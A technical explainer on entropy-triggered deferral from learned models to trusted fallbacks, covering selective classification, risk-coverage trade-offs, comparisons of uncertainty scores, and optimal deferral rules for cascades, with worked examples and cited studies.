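# Entropy-triggered fallback in learned components: selective prediction and the guarantees it can offer

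## How a learned component hands decisions to a trusted fallback

A system with an entropy-triggered fallback has two parts. A trained model, called the learned component, makes most of the decisions. It may be a controller for a power grid, a scheduler that assigns jobs to machines, or a classifier that sorts images. The fallback is a slower procedure that engineers understand well enough to rely on, such as an exact solver, a conservative hand-written rule or a human expert. For each input, the learned component produces probabilities over its possible actions. If those probabilities are spread over several actions, the system treats the spread as a sign of uncertainty and defers, meaning that it passes that decision to the fallback.

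Pairing a fast learned model with a trusted fallback is appealing because most inputs are routine and the model handles them well. It is harder to establish what the combined system guarantees. Deferring 5% of decisions to the fallback does not by itself limit the errors in the other 95%, and a system that rarely errs may still make one ruinous mistake.

Recent designs use quite different fallbacks. Zhang (2026), in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, describes a controller, trained by trial and error on rewards, that sets generators, batteries and transformer taps in a local electricity network. When the controller's uncertainty passes a threshold, a conservative optimisation program takes over. In *HiRO-Nav* (2026), which concerns agents that navigate towards target objects, the fallback is the same model in a slower mode, which reasons step by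 step and generates the action again. This applies more reasoning to each decision, but gives less reason for trust than an independent solver would.

### The decision loop

For one decision, the system works as follows.

1. An input x arrives, for instance the current queue of jobs.
2. The learned component computes a probability p(a) for each of the K actions open to it.
3. The system reduces those K numbers to a single uncertainty score, which is higher when the component is less certain.
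4. It compares the score with a threshold, τ.
5. If the score is at or below τ, the system carries out the learned component's action. If the score is above τ, it drops that action, calls the fallback and carries out what the fallback returns.

The score that gives the arrangement its name is the policy entropy,

H(p) = −Σ p(a) ln p(a),

where the sum runs over the K actions and an action of probability zero contributes nothing. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026), a paper on training language models, glosses it as the flatness of the model's policy. No term of the sum can be negative, so H is at least 0, and it equals 0 only when one action has probability 1. The upper limit takes one more step. H is the average of ln(1/p(a)) under p. Because the logarithm is concave, that average cannot exceed the logarithm of the average of 1/p(a), which is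 at most K. So H never exceeds ln K, the value it takes when all K actions are equally likely.

With four actions, entropy is at most ln 4, about 1.386. Action probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.168, while 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 have an entropy of 1.280. With a threshold of 0.7, the learned component would make the decision in the first case and the fallback would make it in the second.

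Since the ceiling grows with the number of actions, a threshold that suits one task may be meaningless in another. In *Selective Agent Guidance via Entropy*, Bonetta, Merler and colleagues (2026) divide H by ln K, which puts every task on a scale from 0 to 1. During training, their system follows the loop above almost exactly. When the normalised entropy of a small policy exceeds a fixed threshold, the system gets an action from a large vision-language model and executes it. The system has no trusted fallback, though, because the large model's advice may be wrong and the small policy acts alone at evaluation.

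A small change in the threshold τ can greatly change how often a component defers. In *HiRO-Nav*, about 30% of actions had an entropy above 0.6 but only a few exceeded 0.7, so raising τ from 0.6 to 0.7 would eliminate nearly all deferrals.

Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, call a trigger of this type a dependent rejector because it uses the learned component's own output. The learned component has to run on every input, including those it hands to the fallback, so its running time adds to the fallback's. Because the trigger relies on the entropy score, it also misses confident errors, meaning wrong decisions made with low entropy. A separated rejector inspects the input before the learned component runs, which avoids the extra running time. But it can only judge whether an input looks unlike the training data, so it misses familiar-looking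 inputs for which the learned component gives two answers similar probabilities.

### Coverage and selective risk

The idea that a classifier may decline to answer goes back to *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (Chow, 1957), in which Chow sought the lowest error rate for a given rejection rate. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) gave an optimum rejection rule and a general relation between error and rejection rates. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) recast the subject as a trade-off between risk and coverage, and most later work uses those terms.

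In that form, a selective classifier is a pair of functions (f, g). The classifier f gives an answer for every input. The selection function g is 1 where the system accepts that answer and 0 where it does not. An entropy trigger is the particular choice g(x) = 1 when H(p) ≤ τ. Coverage is the share of inputs on which the learned component keeps the decision:

φ = E[g(X)].

Selective risk is the average loss on the kept decisions alone:

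R = E[ℓ(f(X), Y) · g(X)] / φ.

Here Y is the correct answer and ℓ is the loss. If ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, R is the error rate among kept decisions. The numerator is a rate per input, and dividing it by φ makes R a rate per kept decision.

Lowering τ lowers coverage, and if the score ranks inputs sensibly, it also lowers selective risk. Plotting selective risk against coverage for every τ gives the risk-coverage curve. *SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) reports such a curve for a neural network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The baseline score was the network's largest output probability, which is closely related to entropy. The last column below is calculated from the other two, since every error at full coverage is either among the kept images or among the rest.

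| Coverage | Error among kept images | Implied error among the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.79% | – |
| 95% | 4.55% | about 49% |
| 90% | 2.89% | about 42% |
| 80% | 1.05% | about 30% |
| 70% | 0.42% | about 22% |

The network was wrong on nearly half of the 5% of images it was least certain about, so the score was identifying difficult images. *READY or Not* (2026) uses the same curves outside image classification, to judge at what operating point a company's AI agent may act without human review.

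A curve measured on one dataset is useful only if it also holds for later inputs, so τ normally comes from a calibration set, which is data held out from training. When Geifman and El-Yaniv chose a threshold that kept 75% of the training images, the network kept only 64% of the test images, presumably because it was more confident on images it had already fitted.

Even a proper calibration set helps only under an assumption about later inputs, usually that they are exchangeable with the calibration data. This means that shuffling the two together would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one unchanging source are exchangeable, but a sequence with a trend is not. Rabanser (2025) notes in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* that the guarantee of conformal prediction, a family of methods that produce sets of answers with a stated chance of containing the right one, depends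 on exchangeability.

The trigger can fail under distribution shift, when the inputs in use differ from the training or calibration data. Zhang's examples for the power grid are heatwaves that push up demand, storm damage to solar panels, and the slow ageing of cables and transformers. Rabanser points out that under shift the system may abstain too often or accept inputs of a type the model never learned.

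### Abstaining and deferring

A selective classifier abstains by outputting "don't know" for the inputs it rejects, and its evaluation doesn't measure what happens to them next. Abstaining makes sense when a case can remain undecided, but a scheduler has to run the job somewhere.

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, base their account of learning to defer on the point that the value of a deferral depends on both the model and the decision-maker who receives the case. In their two-stage system, a model either predicts or passes the case to an outside decision-maker, who may have information the model lacks. Their example is a skin-cancer detector that is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment and therefore passes them to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising that type, the system would do better to keep the model's uncertain guess. They also proved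 that learning to defer reduces to the older reject option when the outside decision-maker has the same loss on every example. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, reach the same conclusion by replacing the expert's loss with a constant cost, which gives the type of cost rule that Chow studied.

The dependence on both parties can be written exactly. Let b(x) be the fallback's decision. On each input exactly one of the two decides, so the probability that the system errs is

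E[g(X) · 1{f(X) ≠ Y}] + E[(1 − g(X)) · 1{b(X) ≠ Y}],

where 1{…} is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. By the definition of selective risk, the left-hand term is φ · R. The right-hand term is the deferral rate, 1 − φ, times the fallback's error rate on the deferred cases. Hence

total error = coverage × selective risk + deferral rate × fallback error on the deferred cases.

Mozannar and Sontag write the same sum for general losses and allow an added penalty each time the system consults the expert. Because the identity is just arithmetic, it doesn't assume exchangeability or that the score is reliable, and it holds for both last month's log and a probability distribution.

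People most often go wrong on the fallback's error rate, which must be measured on the deferred inputs rather than on all inputs. The trigger defers inputs that are hard for the learned component, and these may be hard for the fallback too. In the photograph example, the error rate on kept images falls from 6.79% at full coverage to 2.89% at 90% coverage. If the fallback is wrong on 42% of the rejected images, the total error is 0.9 × 2.89% + 0.1 × 42%, or 6.8%, about the same as without deferral.

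### A running example

Take an invented scheduler. The learned component decides in 1 ms, including the time to compute its entropy, and the fallback needs a further 100 ms. The system defers 5% of decisions. Of the decisions that the learned component keeps, 0.3% are wrong; of those that the fallback makes, 1% are wrong. The total error is then

0.95 × 0.3% + 0.05 × 1% = 0.285% + 0.05% = 0.335%.

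Every decision takes the initial 1 ms, and one in twenty takes another 100 ms, so the mean time is 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 6 ms and the longest is 101 ms.

In a million decisions, this system makes 3,350 errors, and 2,850 of them come from the learned component when the trigger does not fire. A perfect fallback would remove only the other 500. The fallback has a higher error rate than the learned component, 1% against 0.3%, but it gets the hard cases, so the difference doesn't show that it is worse at deciding. The fallback handles a twentieth of the decisions but accounts for five of the six milliseconds that a decision takes on average.

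### Three different promises

An operator might describe this scheduler by its 5% deferral rate, its 0.335% error rate or a limit on the worst possible outcome. Each description needs different evidence, although people often treat the three as degrees of the same assurance.

A promised deferral rate helps engineers plan for the fallback's workload, such as how many solvers to buy or reviewers to hire. They can estimate the rate from unlabelled data by counting how often the score exceeds τ. The rate implies nothing about accuracy, because a system could meet a promised rate of one in twenty by deferring decisions at random, which would leave the remaining decisions as error-prone as before.

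A promised average error rate concerns accuracy, and checking it takes labelled data. The promise should also specify whether the average covers only kept decisions (0.3%) or all decisions (0.335%). *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (2024) distinguishes two ways of setting the target: fix the coverage and minimise the selective risk, or fix the risk and maximise the coverage. With a given model and score, the operator can adjust only τ, so fixing either coverage or risk means accepting the curve's value for the other. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives an algorithm that certifies a chosen selective risk with high probability.

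Such a guarantee is normally marginal, meaning that it holds on average over inputs but not necessarily for each input or group. If one type of job makes up 1% of the scheduler's traffic, all 3,350 errors could fall on its 10,000 jobs. The error rate for that type would then be about one in three, while the overall rate would still be 0.335%.

A worst-case guarantee covers every input, or every sequence of inputs, that its stated assumptions allow. The scheduler's 101 ms limit is one such guarantee. It holds however often the trigger fires, provided the fallback always finishes within 100 ms and is not busy when called. The scheduler has no similar limit on the damage from a wrong decision, because the 2,850 errors that the learned component makes with low entropy never trigger the fallback.

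Guaranteeing that a learner never errs on the inputs it accepts tends to reduce coverage. El-Yaniv and Wiener studied this guarantee in the favourable setting where labels contain no noise and a perfect classifier exists. For linear classifiers, they constructed a distribution of inputs on which any learner with this guarantee must reject everything. A system that paired such a learner with a trusted fallback would send every input to the fallback, so it would always be slow.

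*A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) illustrates how heavily a wrapped controller can rely on its fallback. On a standard pendulum task, the fallback alone reached the goal in every test episode, while three versions of the learned policy, from weakest to strongest, reached it in 0%, 0% and 77% of episodes. Under the wrapper's conservative setting, all three succeeded every time, but the fallback supplied 99.5%, 92.0% and 88.3% of the actions. This success rate is an average over test episodes, and a worst-case bound would also have to cover starting positions that nobody tried. With the strongest policy, the hybrid also scored better on average than either component alone, at −215 against −341 for the policy and −373 for the fallback.

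## What policy entropy measures, and how it compares with other warning signals

Entropy is one of several numbers that a system can compute from the learned component's probabilities and compare with τ. The maximum probability and the margin are at least as common. The maximum probability is the probability of the most likely action, and the margin is the difference between the probabilities of the two most likely actions. Both fall as the component becomes less certain, so a system that uses either one defers when it is low.

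### Three scores from the same probabilities

With only two actions, all three scores rank inputs in the same order. If the most likely action has probability m, the margin is 2m − 1, and the entropy falls steadily as m rises from 0.5 to 1. With three or more actions, the scores can rank inputs differently.

| | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 0.5 on each of two actions | 0.6 on one action, 0.04 on each of the other ten |
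| Entropy | 0.69 | 1.59 |
| Maximum probability | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Margin | 0 | 0.56 |

B is less certain than A when measured by entropy, and a threshold of 1.0 would defer B and keep A, but A is less certain when measured by maximum probability or margin. Suppose that every error counts the same, that each probability is the true chance that the action is correct, and that the component takes its most likely action. It is then wrong with probability 1 − m, which is 50% on A and 40% on B. If the system can defer only one of the two inputs, and the fallback handles both equally well, it should defer A.

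The entropy ordering is wrong because entropy also depends on how the remaining probability is spread over the other actions, which doesn't affect whether the most likely action is correct. With m = 0.6 and eleven actions, the chance of error is always 40%, but the entropy ranges from 0.67, when one other action has the remaining 0.4, to 1.59, when it is split equally among the other ten, as in B.

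The margin can mislead too. One policy might assign probabilities of 0.5, 0.45 and 0.05 to three actions, while another assigns 0.4 to one action and 0.1 to each of six others. The first policy has the smaller margin (0.05 versus 0.3), but its most likely action is wrong less often (50% of the time versus 60%). A small margin means that a slight change in the probabilities would change the chosen action, which isn't the same as a high chance of error.

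All this assumes that the component takes its most likely action. Many policies draw an action at random from p, so the chance of a correct action is Σ p(a)². The error rate is then 50% on A and 62% on B, so entropy ranks these two inputs correctly for a sampling policy. If some wrong actions do more harm than others, none of the three scores is enough, because they depend only on the probabilities and not on which action each probability belongs to.

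### Randomness in the task and ignorance in the model

Suppose a scheduler gives each of two machines a probability of 0.5 of finishing a job sooner. The entropy is ln 2 whether the scheduler has handled thousands of similar jobs, with each machine faster half the time, or has never handled a job like it.

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) give the usual names for this distinction in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a survey of systems in which language models plan and use tools. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the task, and epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's ignorance. More training data reduces epistemic uncertainty but generally not aleatoric uncertainty. They consider a single score too coarse for such systems, partly because noisy tools and changing surroundings add uncertainty that cannot be estimated by inspecting the model.

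The distinction matters for deferral because the fallback may be able to help with only one kind of uncertainty. An exact solver can work out the right machine for an unfamiliar job. But if the outcome is random given everything the system knows, a solver with the same inputs will do no better than the learned component, and deferring only adds delay. A fallback with extra information, such as a human who can call the machine room, might still help.

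A common way to separate the two is to train several models on the same data from different random starting points. Let p₁, …, p_M be their probabilities for one input and p̄ the average of them. Then

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ H(p_m) + (1/M) Σ KL(p_m ‖ p̄),

where KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) ln(p(a)/q(a)), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far p is from q. The first term is the average entropy of the individual models and serves as the estimate of task randomness. The second is their disagreement and serves as the estimate of ignorance. If two models both give (0.5, 0.5), the total of 0.69 is all task randomness. If one gives (0.99, 0.01) and the other (0.01, 0.99), the total is again 0.69, but 0.64 of it is disagreement. A single model gives no way to make this split. Nor is the split itself secure, since models that share training data can all be confident, and all wrong, far from that data.

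### When several actions are equally good

Unlike a classifier, a policy trained on rewards isn't trained to estimate the chance that each of its choices is correct. If two actions lead to the same result, the policy earns the same reward however it divides probability between them, so its entropy can be high even when neither would be a mistake.

*What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) measured how much of a policy's entropy is of this harmless type. ProcGen is a suite of simple video games with automatically generated levels. Every game offers 15 actions, so entropy can reach ln 15, or 2.71, but those actions have only 4 to 11 distinct effects, depending on the game. In *miner*, for instance, three of the actions move the player left. A policy that was certain to go left but split its probability equally among those three would have an entropy of ln 3, about 1.10.

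If c is a group of equivalent actions and P(c) their combined probability, the entropy splits exactly into two parts:

H(actions) = H(groups) + Σ P(c) · H(actions within c).

Only the first part concerns what the policy will do. Keshari found that the second part, the spread among actions with identical effects, made up 32% to 66% of the entropy, depending on the game. The table shows five of the eight games. The scores come from levels the policy had not trained on, and the last column gives the score of a player that presses buttons at random.

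| Game | Mean entropy | Share on equivalent actions | Policy's score | Random score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| starpilot | 1.79 | 37% | 18.35 | 1.67 |
| fruitbot | 2.08 | 66% | 22.89 | −2.66 |
| miner | 2.09 | 66% | 5.93 | 1.17 |
| dodgeball | 2.43 | 32% | 1.09 | 0.47 |
| heist | 2.57 | 34% | 2.88 | 3.15 |

In *heist*, entropy was at 95% of its maximum and the policy did no better than chance, so the warning was justified. In *miner*, entropy was at 77% of its maximum, yet the policy scored five times the random score. A cut-off of 2.0 would flag six of the eight games. When Keshari added up the probabilities of equivalent actions in each state and scaled the cut-off to match, only two games remained above it. Dividing entropy by ln K, as Bonetta and colleagues do, would not correct for equivalent actions, because K counts buttons rather than distinct effects.

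The training method also raises entropy on purpose. Keshari used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Its objective includes an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping the probabilities spread out so that the policy continues to try alternatives. Some of the remaining entropy therefore comes from this bonus and is weak evidence of how hard the decision is.

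These policies had fairly short training runs, and the comparison is between whole games, so it doesn't measure how many individual mistakes an entropy trigger would catch within one game. Still, it shows that high average entropy is weak evidence that a policy is incompetent.

### Lower entropy without better answers

Reinforcement learning can also lower entropy. Developers often train language models by rewarding answers that pass an automatic check, such as matching the known solution to a mathematics problem. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) reports that the entropy of an answer's first token (a word or word fragment) fell steadily during such training. A system that kept an entropy threshold chosen before the training would defer less often afterwards, whether or not its answers had improved.

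Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, followed Qwen3-8B, an open eight-billion-parameter model, through this type of training and tested it on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. They also grouped answers by confidence and measured how far confidence exceeded accuracy in the overconfident groups. This excess grew from 0.312 to 0.362, so confidence rose faster than accuracy.

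Their explanation starts from the reward, which depends only on whether the answer is correct. A model that puts all its probability on one correct answer earns the maximum reward, so there is no advantage in leaving some probability on alternatives. Because the model's outputs change smoothly with its inputs, it will be almost as certain of the same answer on a slightly different question for which that answer is wrong.

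If a model's confidence rose uniformly, the operator could compensate by moving τ. The trigger would be damaged if confidence became less able to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Before training, the model generally gave higher probabilities to its correct answers than to its incorrect ones. Training raised both and narrowed the gap between them. An entropy bonus reduced this effect, and an entropy penalty made it worse. The entropy of the model's predictions on a prompt correlated only weakly with the accuracy of its answers.

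In many of the models *EDGE-GRPO* (2025) examined, about half of the incorrect responses had below-average entropy, and nearly a third of the correct ones had above-average entropy. For those models, a threshold at the average would miss about half of the errors and send nearly a third of the correct answers to the fallback.

A trigger needs confidence to correlate with accuracy across the answers of one finished model. That correlation can weaken even while the model's average confidence and average accuracy rise together during training. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) seems to point the other way, but its result is a correlation of averages during training. It trained two models with seven billion parameters on no reward except their own confidence, and their accuracy on mathematics problems rose along with their confidence.

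Ma and colleagues responded by training the model's reasoning and its confidence estimates separately. Their model states its confidence after reasoning, and the reward for that statement does not affect the reasoning. Across five mathematics benchmarks, this cut the average difference between confidence and accuracy from 0.435 in the original model to 0.128, and accuracy matched that of ordinary training. A system built on such a model would do better to compare τ with the stated confidence than with the entropy.

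### Three triggers for a video-streaming policy

*Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rotman, Schapira and Tamar, 2020) reports an early experiment that compared different warning signals in a complete hybrid. The learned component was Pensieve, a neural policy that chooses the quality at which a player downloads each few seconds of video. The fallback was a simple, widely tested rule based on the player's buffer, the video it has already downloaded. Viewers' experience counted as better when the quality was high and worse when playback stalled or the quality kept changing.

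They built three versions of the hybrid, each with its own trigger:

- **Novel inputs.** A detector learned what recent network speeds looked like in the training data. After three unfamiliar readings in a row, the fallback took over.
- **Disagreement among policies.** Five copies of Pensieve trained on the same data from different random starting points. At each step the system dropped the two most unusual outputs and added up the divergences of the other three from their average. It switched when this sum fluctuated too much over several steps.
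- **Disagreement among value estimates.** Five networks learned to predict the future reward of a single policy, and the system treated their disagreement in the same way.

The six datasets came from mobile networks in Norway and Belgium and from four artificial distributions of network speed. To compare the triggers fairly, Rotman and colleagues set the thresholds so that all three hybrids performed equally well when the training and test data came from the same source. In those conditions, Pensieve alone beat the fallback on all six datasets, and the hybrids came in between. They did worse than Pensieve alone because false alarms switched them to the fallback unnecessarily.

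They then tested all 30 pairs in which training and test data came from different sources. Pensieve alone usually did worse than the fallback, and sometimes worse than choosing the quality at random. Each hybrid improved on Pensieve alone in the worst case, the mean and the median. Novelty detection had the best mean and the best worst case, while disagreement among value estimates produced the best single result.

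Disagreement among policies did worst. Its median was slightly better than the other two, but its mean was below that of random choice, which suggests that a few very bad failures outweighed many adequate results. Rotman and colleagues conjecture that the five policies had each learned a different good way to stream video. The policies therefore disagreed even on familiar data, and the threshold had to be set high to avoid constant false alarms. The high threshold then kept the hybrid from detecting real changes in the network.

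Apart from the discarded outputs and the constant factor, the quantity they used is the disagreement term in the formula given earlier. That term is meant to isolate ignorance, and it can do so when there is one correct answer for the models to converge on. But two policies may differ even when both are competent. The value networks avoided this problem because they all estimated the same quantity, the future reward of one policy.

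Rotman and colleagues did not test the plain entropy of a single policy, so their experiment doesn't show how it compares with the other signals. The same difficulty could well affect it, because if equally good actions raise entropy on familiar inputs, a threshold high enough to avoid false alarms on those inputs may be too high to catch a change in the network. Novelty detection was also faster than policy disagreement. It trained in under eight seconds and took about 0.5 ms per decision, while policy disagreement took about eight hours of training per policy and 3 ms per decision.

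### Entropy, novelty and random deferral on YRC-Bench

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) did test entropy, and on a much wider range of tasks. Its benchmark, YRC-Bench (for "yield and request control"), has 19 environments: three grid mazes, eleven ProcGen games and five tasks for a simulated robot arm. In each, the learned component trains on one version of the task and is then tested on a harder or unfamiliar one. At every step it can act or pass control to an expert policy, which serves as the fallback. The score is the task reward minus a penalty for each use of the expert, averaged over a range of penalty sizes.

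The rule for deferring has to be fixed before the component has worked with the expert, so Danesh and colleagues chose thresholds by simulating that interaction on the training tasks. A deliberately weakened copy of the component acted as the learner, and the component itself acted as the expert.

The study compared 23 methods and evaluated more than 2,600 coordination policies, which are rules for deciding who acts. No method ranked first in more than 3 of the 19 environments. One of the strongest called the expert at random, at a rate chosen in the rehearsal. To test whether an entropy trigger helps, an operator should therefore compare it with random deferral at the same rate.

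Five of the scores came from the component's output: entropy, margin, maximum probability and two computed from the raw numbers (logits) that the network turns into probabilities. Pooled together, they significantly outperformed Deep SVDD, a neural detector of unfamiliar inputs, in 10 of the 19 environments, most clearly in the games and the robot tasks. Because the comparison pools the scores, it doesn't show that entropy in particular is better than Deep SVDD. Among the few cases where a simple method came close to the best possible result, Danesh and colleagues highlight the largest logit in one maze and the margin in another. They also ran Deep SVDD with its default settings, and a tuned detector might have done better.

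This result seems to be the opposite of Rotman and colleagues' finding that novelty detection was the safest choice. Different inputs may explain much of the difference. Their detector used the means and standard deviations of a short history of network speeds, which make a change of network easy to see. In most of YRC-Bench, the detector used images or features computed from them, and an image can look new without requiring a different action.

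As an upper reference point, Danesh and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a coordination policy with access to the expert and the test tasks, which a real designer would not have. Using this method to propose the deferral rules gave substantially better results in 10 of the 19 environments. On a box-packing robot task, even the weakest variant of the reference scored 0.83, against 0.73 for the best ordinary method. On the other four robot tasks, the reference was ahead by 21% to 40%. Replacing the rehearsal with perfect knowledge of test performance helped much less. Most of the gap therefore came from the rules themselves, each of which compares a single score with a threshold, rather than from how the thresholds were selected.

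In 15 of the 19 environments, the reference policy also did better when given the raw observation than when given only the component's internal features or output probabilities. Danesh and colleagues infer that a component trained only to act on its own does not acquire uncertainty information that is easy to extract. Entropy is computed from the output probabilities alone, so it cannot recover information they lack.

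### Ranking quality and the gap to a perfect ordering

Only the order of the scores matters when they are compared with a threshold. For any strictly increasing function φ, s(x) ≤ τ exactly when φ(s(x)) ≤ φ(τ). The learned component therefore handles the same decisions if every entropy is doubled, squared or mapped to an estimated error rate, provided the operator adjusts the threshold to match.

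Calibration and ranking are easy to confuse. A confidence score is calibrated if its values are correct as probabilities, for instance if 80% of the answers given with confidence 0.8 are right. It ranks well if wrong answers tend to get lower confidence than right ones. A model that is right 80% of the time and reports 0.8 on every input is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't be used to tell which answers are more likely to be wrong.

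Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measure ranking against an ideal. Suppose the component has accuracy a when it decides everything. A perfect ordering would accept every correct decision before any wrong one, so its accuracy at coverage c would be

1 if c ≤ a, and a/c if c > a.

The selective classification gap is this ideal accuracy minus the real system's accuracy at the same coverage. For the CIFAR-10 network of Geifman and El-Yaniv, a is 93.21%. At 95% coverage, a perfect ordering would leave an error rate of 1.88% among the kept images, but the network's error rate was 4.55%, a gap of 2.67 percentage points. At 90% coverage, the ideal error rate is zero, so the gap equals the network's error rate of 2.89 percentage points.

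Not all of the gap is the fault of the score. Rabanser and Papernot bound it by a sum of five terms:

- **Noise in the task**, which even the best possible classifier could not avoid.
- **Limits of the model**, which may be too simple to represent the best decision rule.
- **Ranking error**, from accepting the wrong set of inputs.
- **Sampling error**, from measuring on a finite dataset.
- **Practical slack**, chiefly imperfect training and distribution shift.

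Let η(x) be the chance that the component is right on input x. The ranking error at coverage c is the average of η over the fraction c of inputs where η is highest, minus the average of η over the inputs the system actually keeps. If inputs A and B from the eleven-action example were equally common and the system kept half of them, a perfect ranking would keep B, where the component has a 60% chance of being right. Ranking by entropy would keep A, where the chance is 50%, so the ranking error would be 0.10.

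Temperature scaling, the most widely used method of recalibration, mostly leaves this term alone. It divides all of a network's logits by a constant T before turning them into probabilities, which can change the order of the inputs only when there are three or more classes. In an example from Rabanser and Papernot, two inputs with logits (−2, −3, −3) and (0, −0.1, −3) have maximum probabilities of 0.576 and 0.512 at T = 1 but 0.411 and 0.428 at T = 3, so their order reverses. Such swaps require an unusual match between the two sets of logits. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in a hundred classes, temperature scaling made the probabilities much better calibrated but left the gap largely unchanged. Recalibration by binning can even do harm, because it gives many inputs the same score and so destroys their order.

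Methods that reorder the inputs did reduce the gap. The most effective method in these experiments averaged the predictions of five networks with different random starting points. Averaging also worked for Gemma 3, an open language model, on multiple-choice questions. These results are compatible with the poor showing of the five Pensieve policies, because each photograph has one correct label. Independently trained networks can agree on that label, so their disagreement is informative. Averaging requires five runs of the model for every decision, which matters if the learned component is used for its speed.

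Noise limits how well any score can perform. For the four-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, the gap, averaged over all levels of coverage, was 0.107 on a broad knowledge test, 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 on the noisiest quarter. An operator who sees a large gap therefore needs to know whether a better score would help before developing one. In a test that Rabanser and Papernot describe, a second model learns to predict, from the input and the component's internal features, whether the component will be wrong. If its predictions beat the component's own confidence score, that score's ranking is missing usable information, and the second model's output is itself a candidate for the trigger.

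## When deferring improves the result

The benefit of deferring an input also depends on how well the fallback would handle it, so even a score that ranks the learned component's errors perfectly can lead to deferring the wrong inputs. The classical theory avoids this complication by assigning every rejection the same penalty.

### Chow's rule

Suppose that an error costs 1, a correct answer costs nothing and a rejection costs c. Let m(x) be the true probability of the most likely class for input x. A classifier that answers with that class is wrong with probability 1 − m(x), so answering has an expected cost of 1 − m(x), while rejecting costs c. Chow's rule is to reject when rejecting is cheaper:

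1 − m(x) > c, or equivalently m(x) < 1 − c.

Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a correct answer has a loss of 0, and deferring has a loss of c = 0.1. The classifier should then answer only if it is at least 90% likely to be right. No other rule has a lower expected loss, because this one picks the option with the lower expected loss on every input.

The rule needs the true probabilities, but a network supplies only estimates. If a network's confidence is 0.95 on inputs where it is right 80% of the time, a system with c = 0.1 keeps those inputs and incurs an average loss of 0.2 on each instead of 0.1. The rule also assumes that every rejection incurs the same loss. That is realistic if rejected forms go to a clerk who always reads them correctly for a set wage. The loss varies if the fallback is a solver or a second model that makes more errors on some inputs than on others.

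### A fallback that makes mistakes

Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, derive the best rule for a cascade, in which a small model passes some inputs to a larger one. Let η₁(x) be the probability that the learned component is right on input x, and η₂(x) the same probability for the fallback. The cost c now covers only the call to the fallback, including any delay, and its unit is one error. Compared with keeping the decision, deferring input x changes the expected cost by

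η₁(x) − η₂(x) + c.

The system loses the learned component's chance of being right, gains the fallback's and pays for the call. Total cost is lowest if the system defers wherever this sum is negative, so the best rule is to

defer when η₂(x) − η₁(x) > c.

If some errors do more harm than others, the system should compare expected losses instead of error probabilities. It should defer when the learned component's expected loss on an input exceeds the fallback's expected loss on the same input plus the penalty for calling the fallback.

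Chow's rule is the special case in which the fallback is always right. If the fallback has the same accuracy a on every input, the system should defer when η₁(x) < a − c. Suppose the scheduler's fallback is right 99% of the time on every type of job, and the operator would accept 50 fallback calls to avoid one error. Then c is 0.02, and the system should keep the learned component's decision whenever it is at least 97% likely to be right.

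When an operator has a limit on the deferral rate instead of a price per call, the best policy is to defer the inputs with the largest η₂(x) − η₁(x), as long as the difference is positive.

Entropy depends only on the learned component, so it can miss this difference completely. The table gives three invented types of job, each with two possible machines, under the assumption that the learned component's probabilities are correct.

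| Type of job | Component's probabilities | Entropy | Component's error | Fallback's error | Errors avoided per 100 deferrals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The faster machine is a matter of chance | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.69 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| The solver's data on one machine are out of date | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.67 | 40% | 55% | −15 |
| The job is unusual, but the solver can calculate the answer | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.50 | 20% | 1% | 19 |

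A threshold of 0.6 defers the first two types and keeps the third. If the three are equally common, the total error is 41.7%, compared with 36.7% for the learned component alone. Deferring only the third type would reduce the error to 30.3% with half as many calls to the fallback. Lin and colleagues similarly argue that the decision to intervene on a language-model agent should depend on how much the intervention would change the outcome, not just on how likely the agent is to fail.

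### When a confidence threshold is enough

Thresholds on confidence still work well in many cascades, and Jitkrittum and colleagues proved a result that helps explain why. If ranking inputs by η₁(x) gives the same order as ranking them by η₁(x) − η₂(x), then a threshold on η₁(x) matches the accuracy of the best rule at every deferral rate.

A fallback with constant accuracy satisfies this condition. So does a fallback that is less accurate on the same inputs as the learned component, as long as its accuracy falls more slowly. If the component's accuracy drops from 90% on easy inputs to 50% on hard ones while the fallback's drops from 99% to 80%, the advantage of deferring grows from 9 to 30 percentage points. It is then still best to defer the inputs that the component is least likely to get right. The result concerns the component's true chance of being right, so an entropy trigger also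 has to rank the inputs by that chance.

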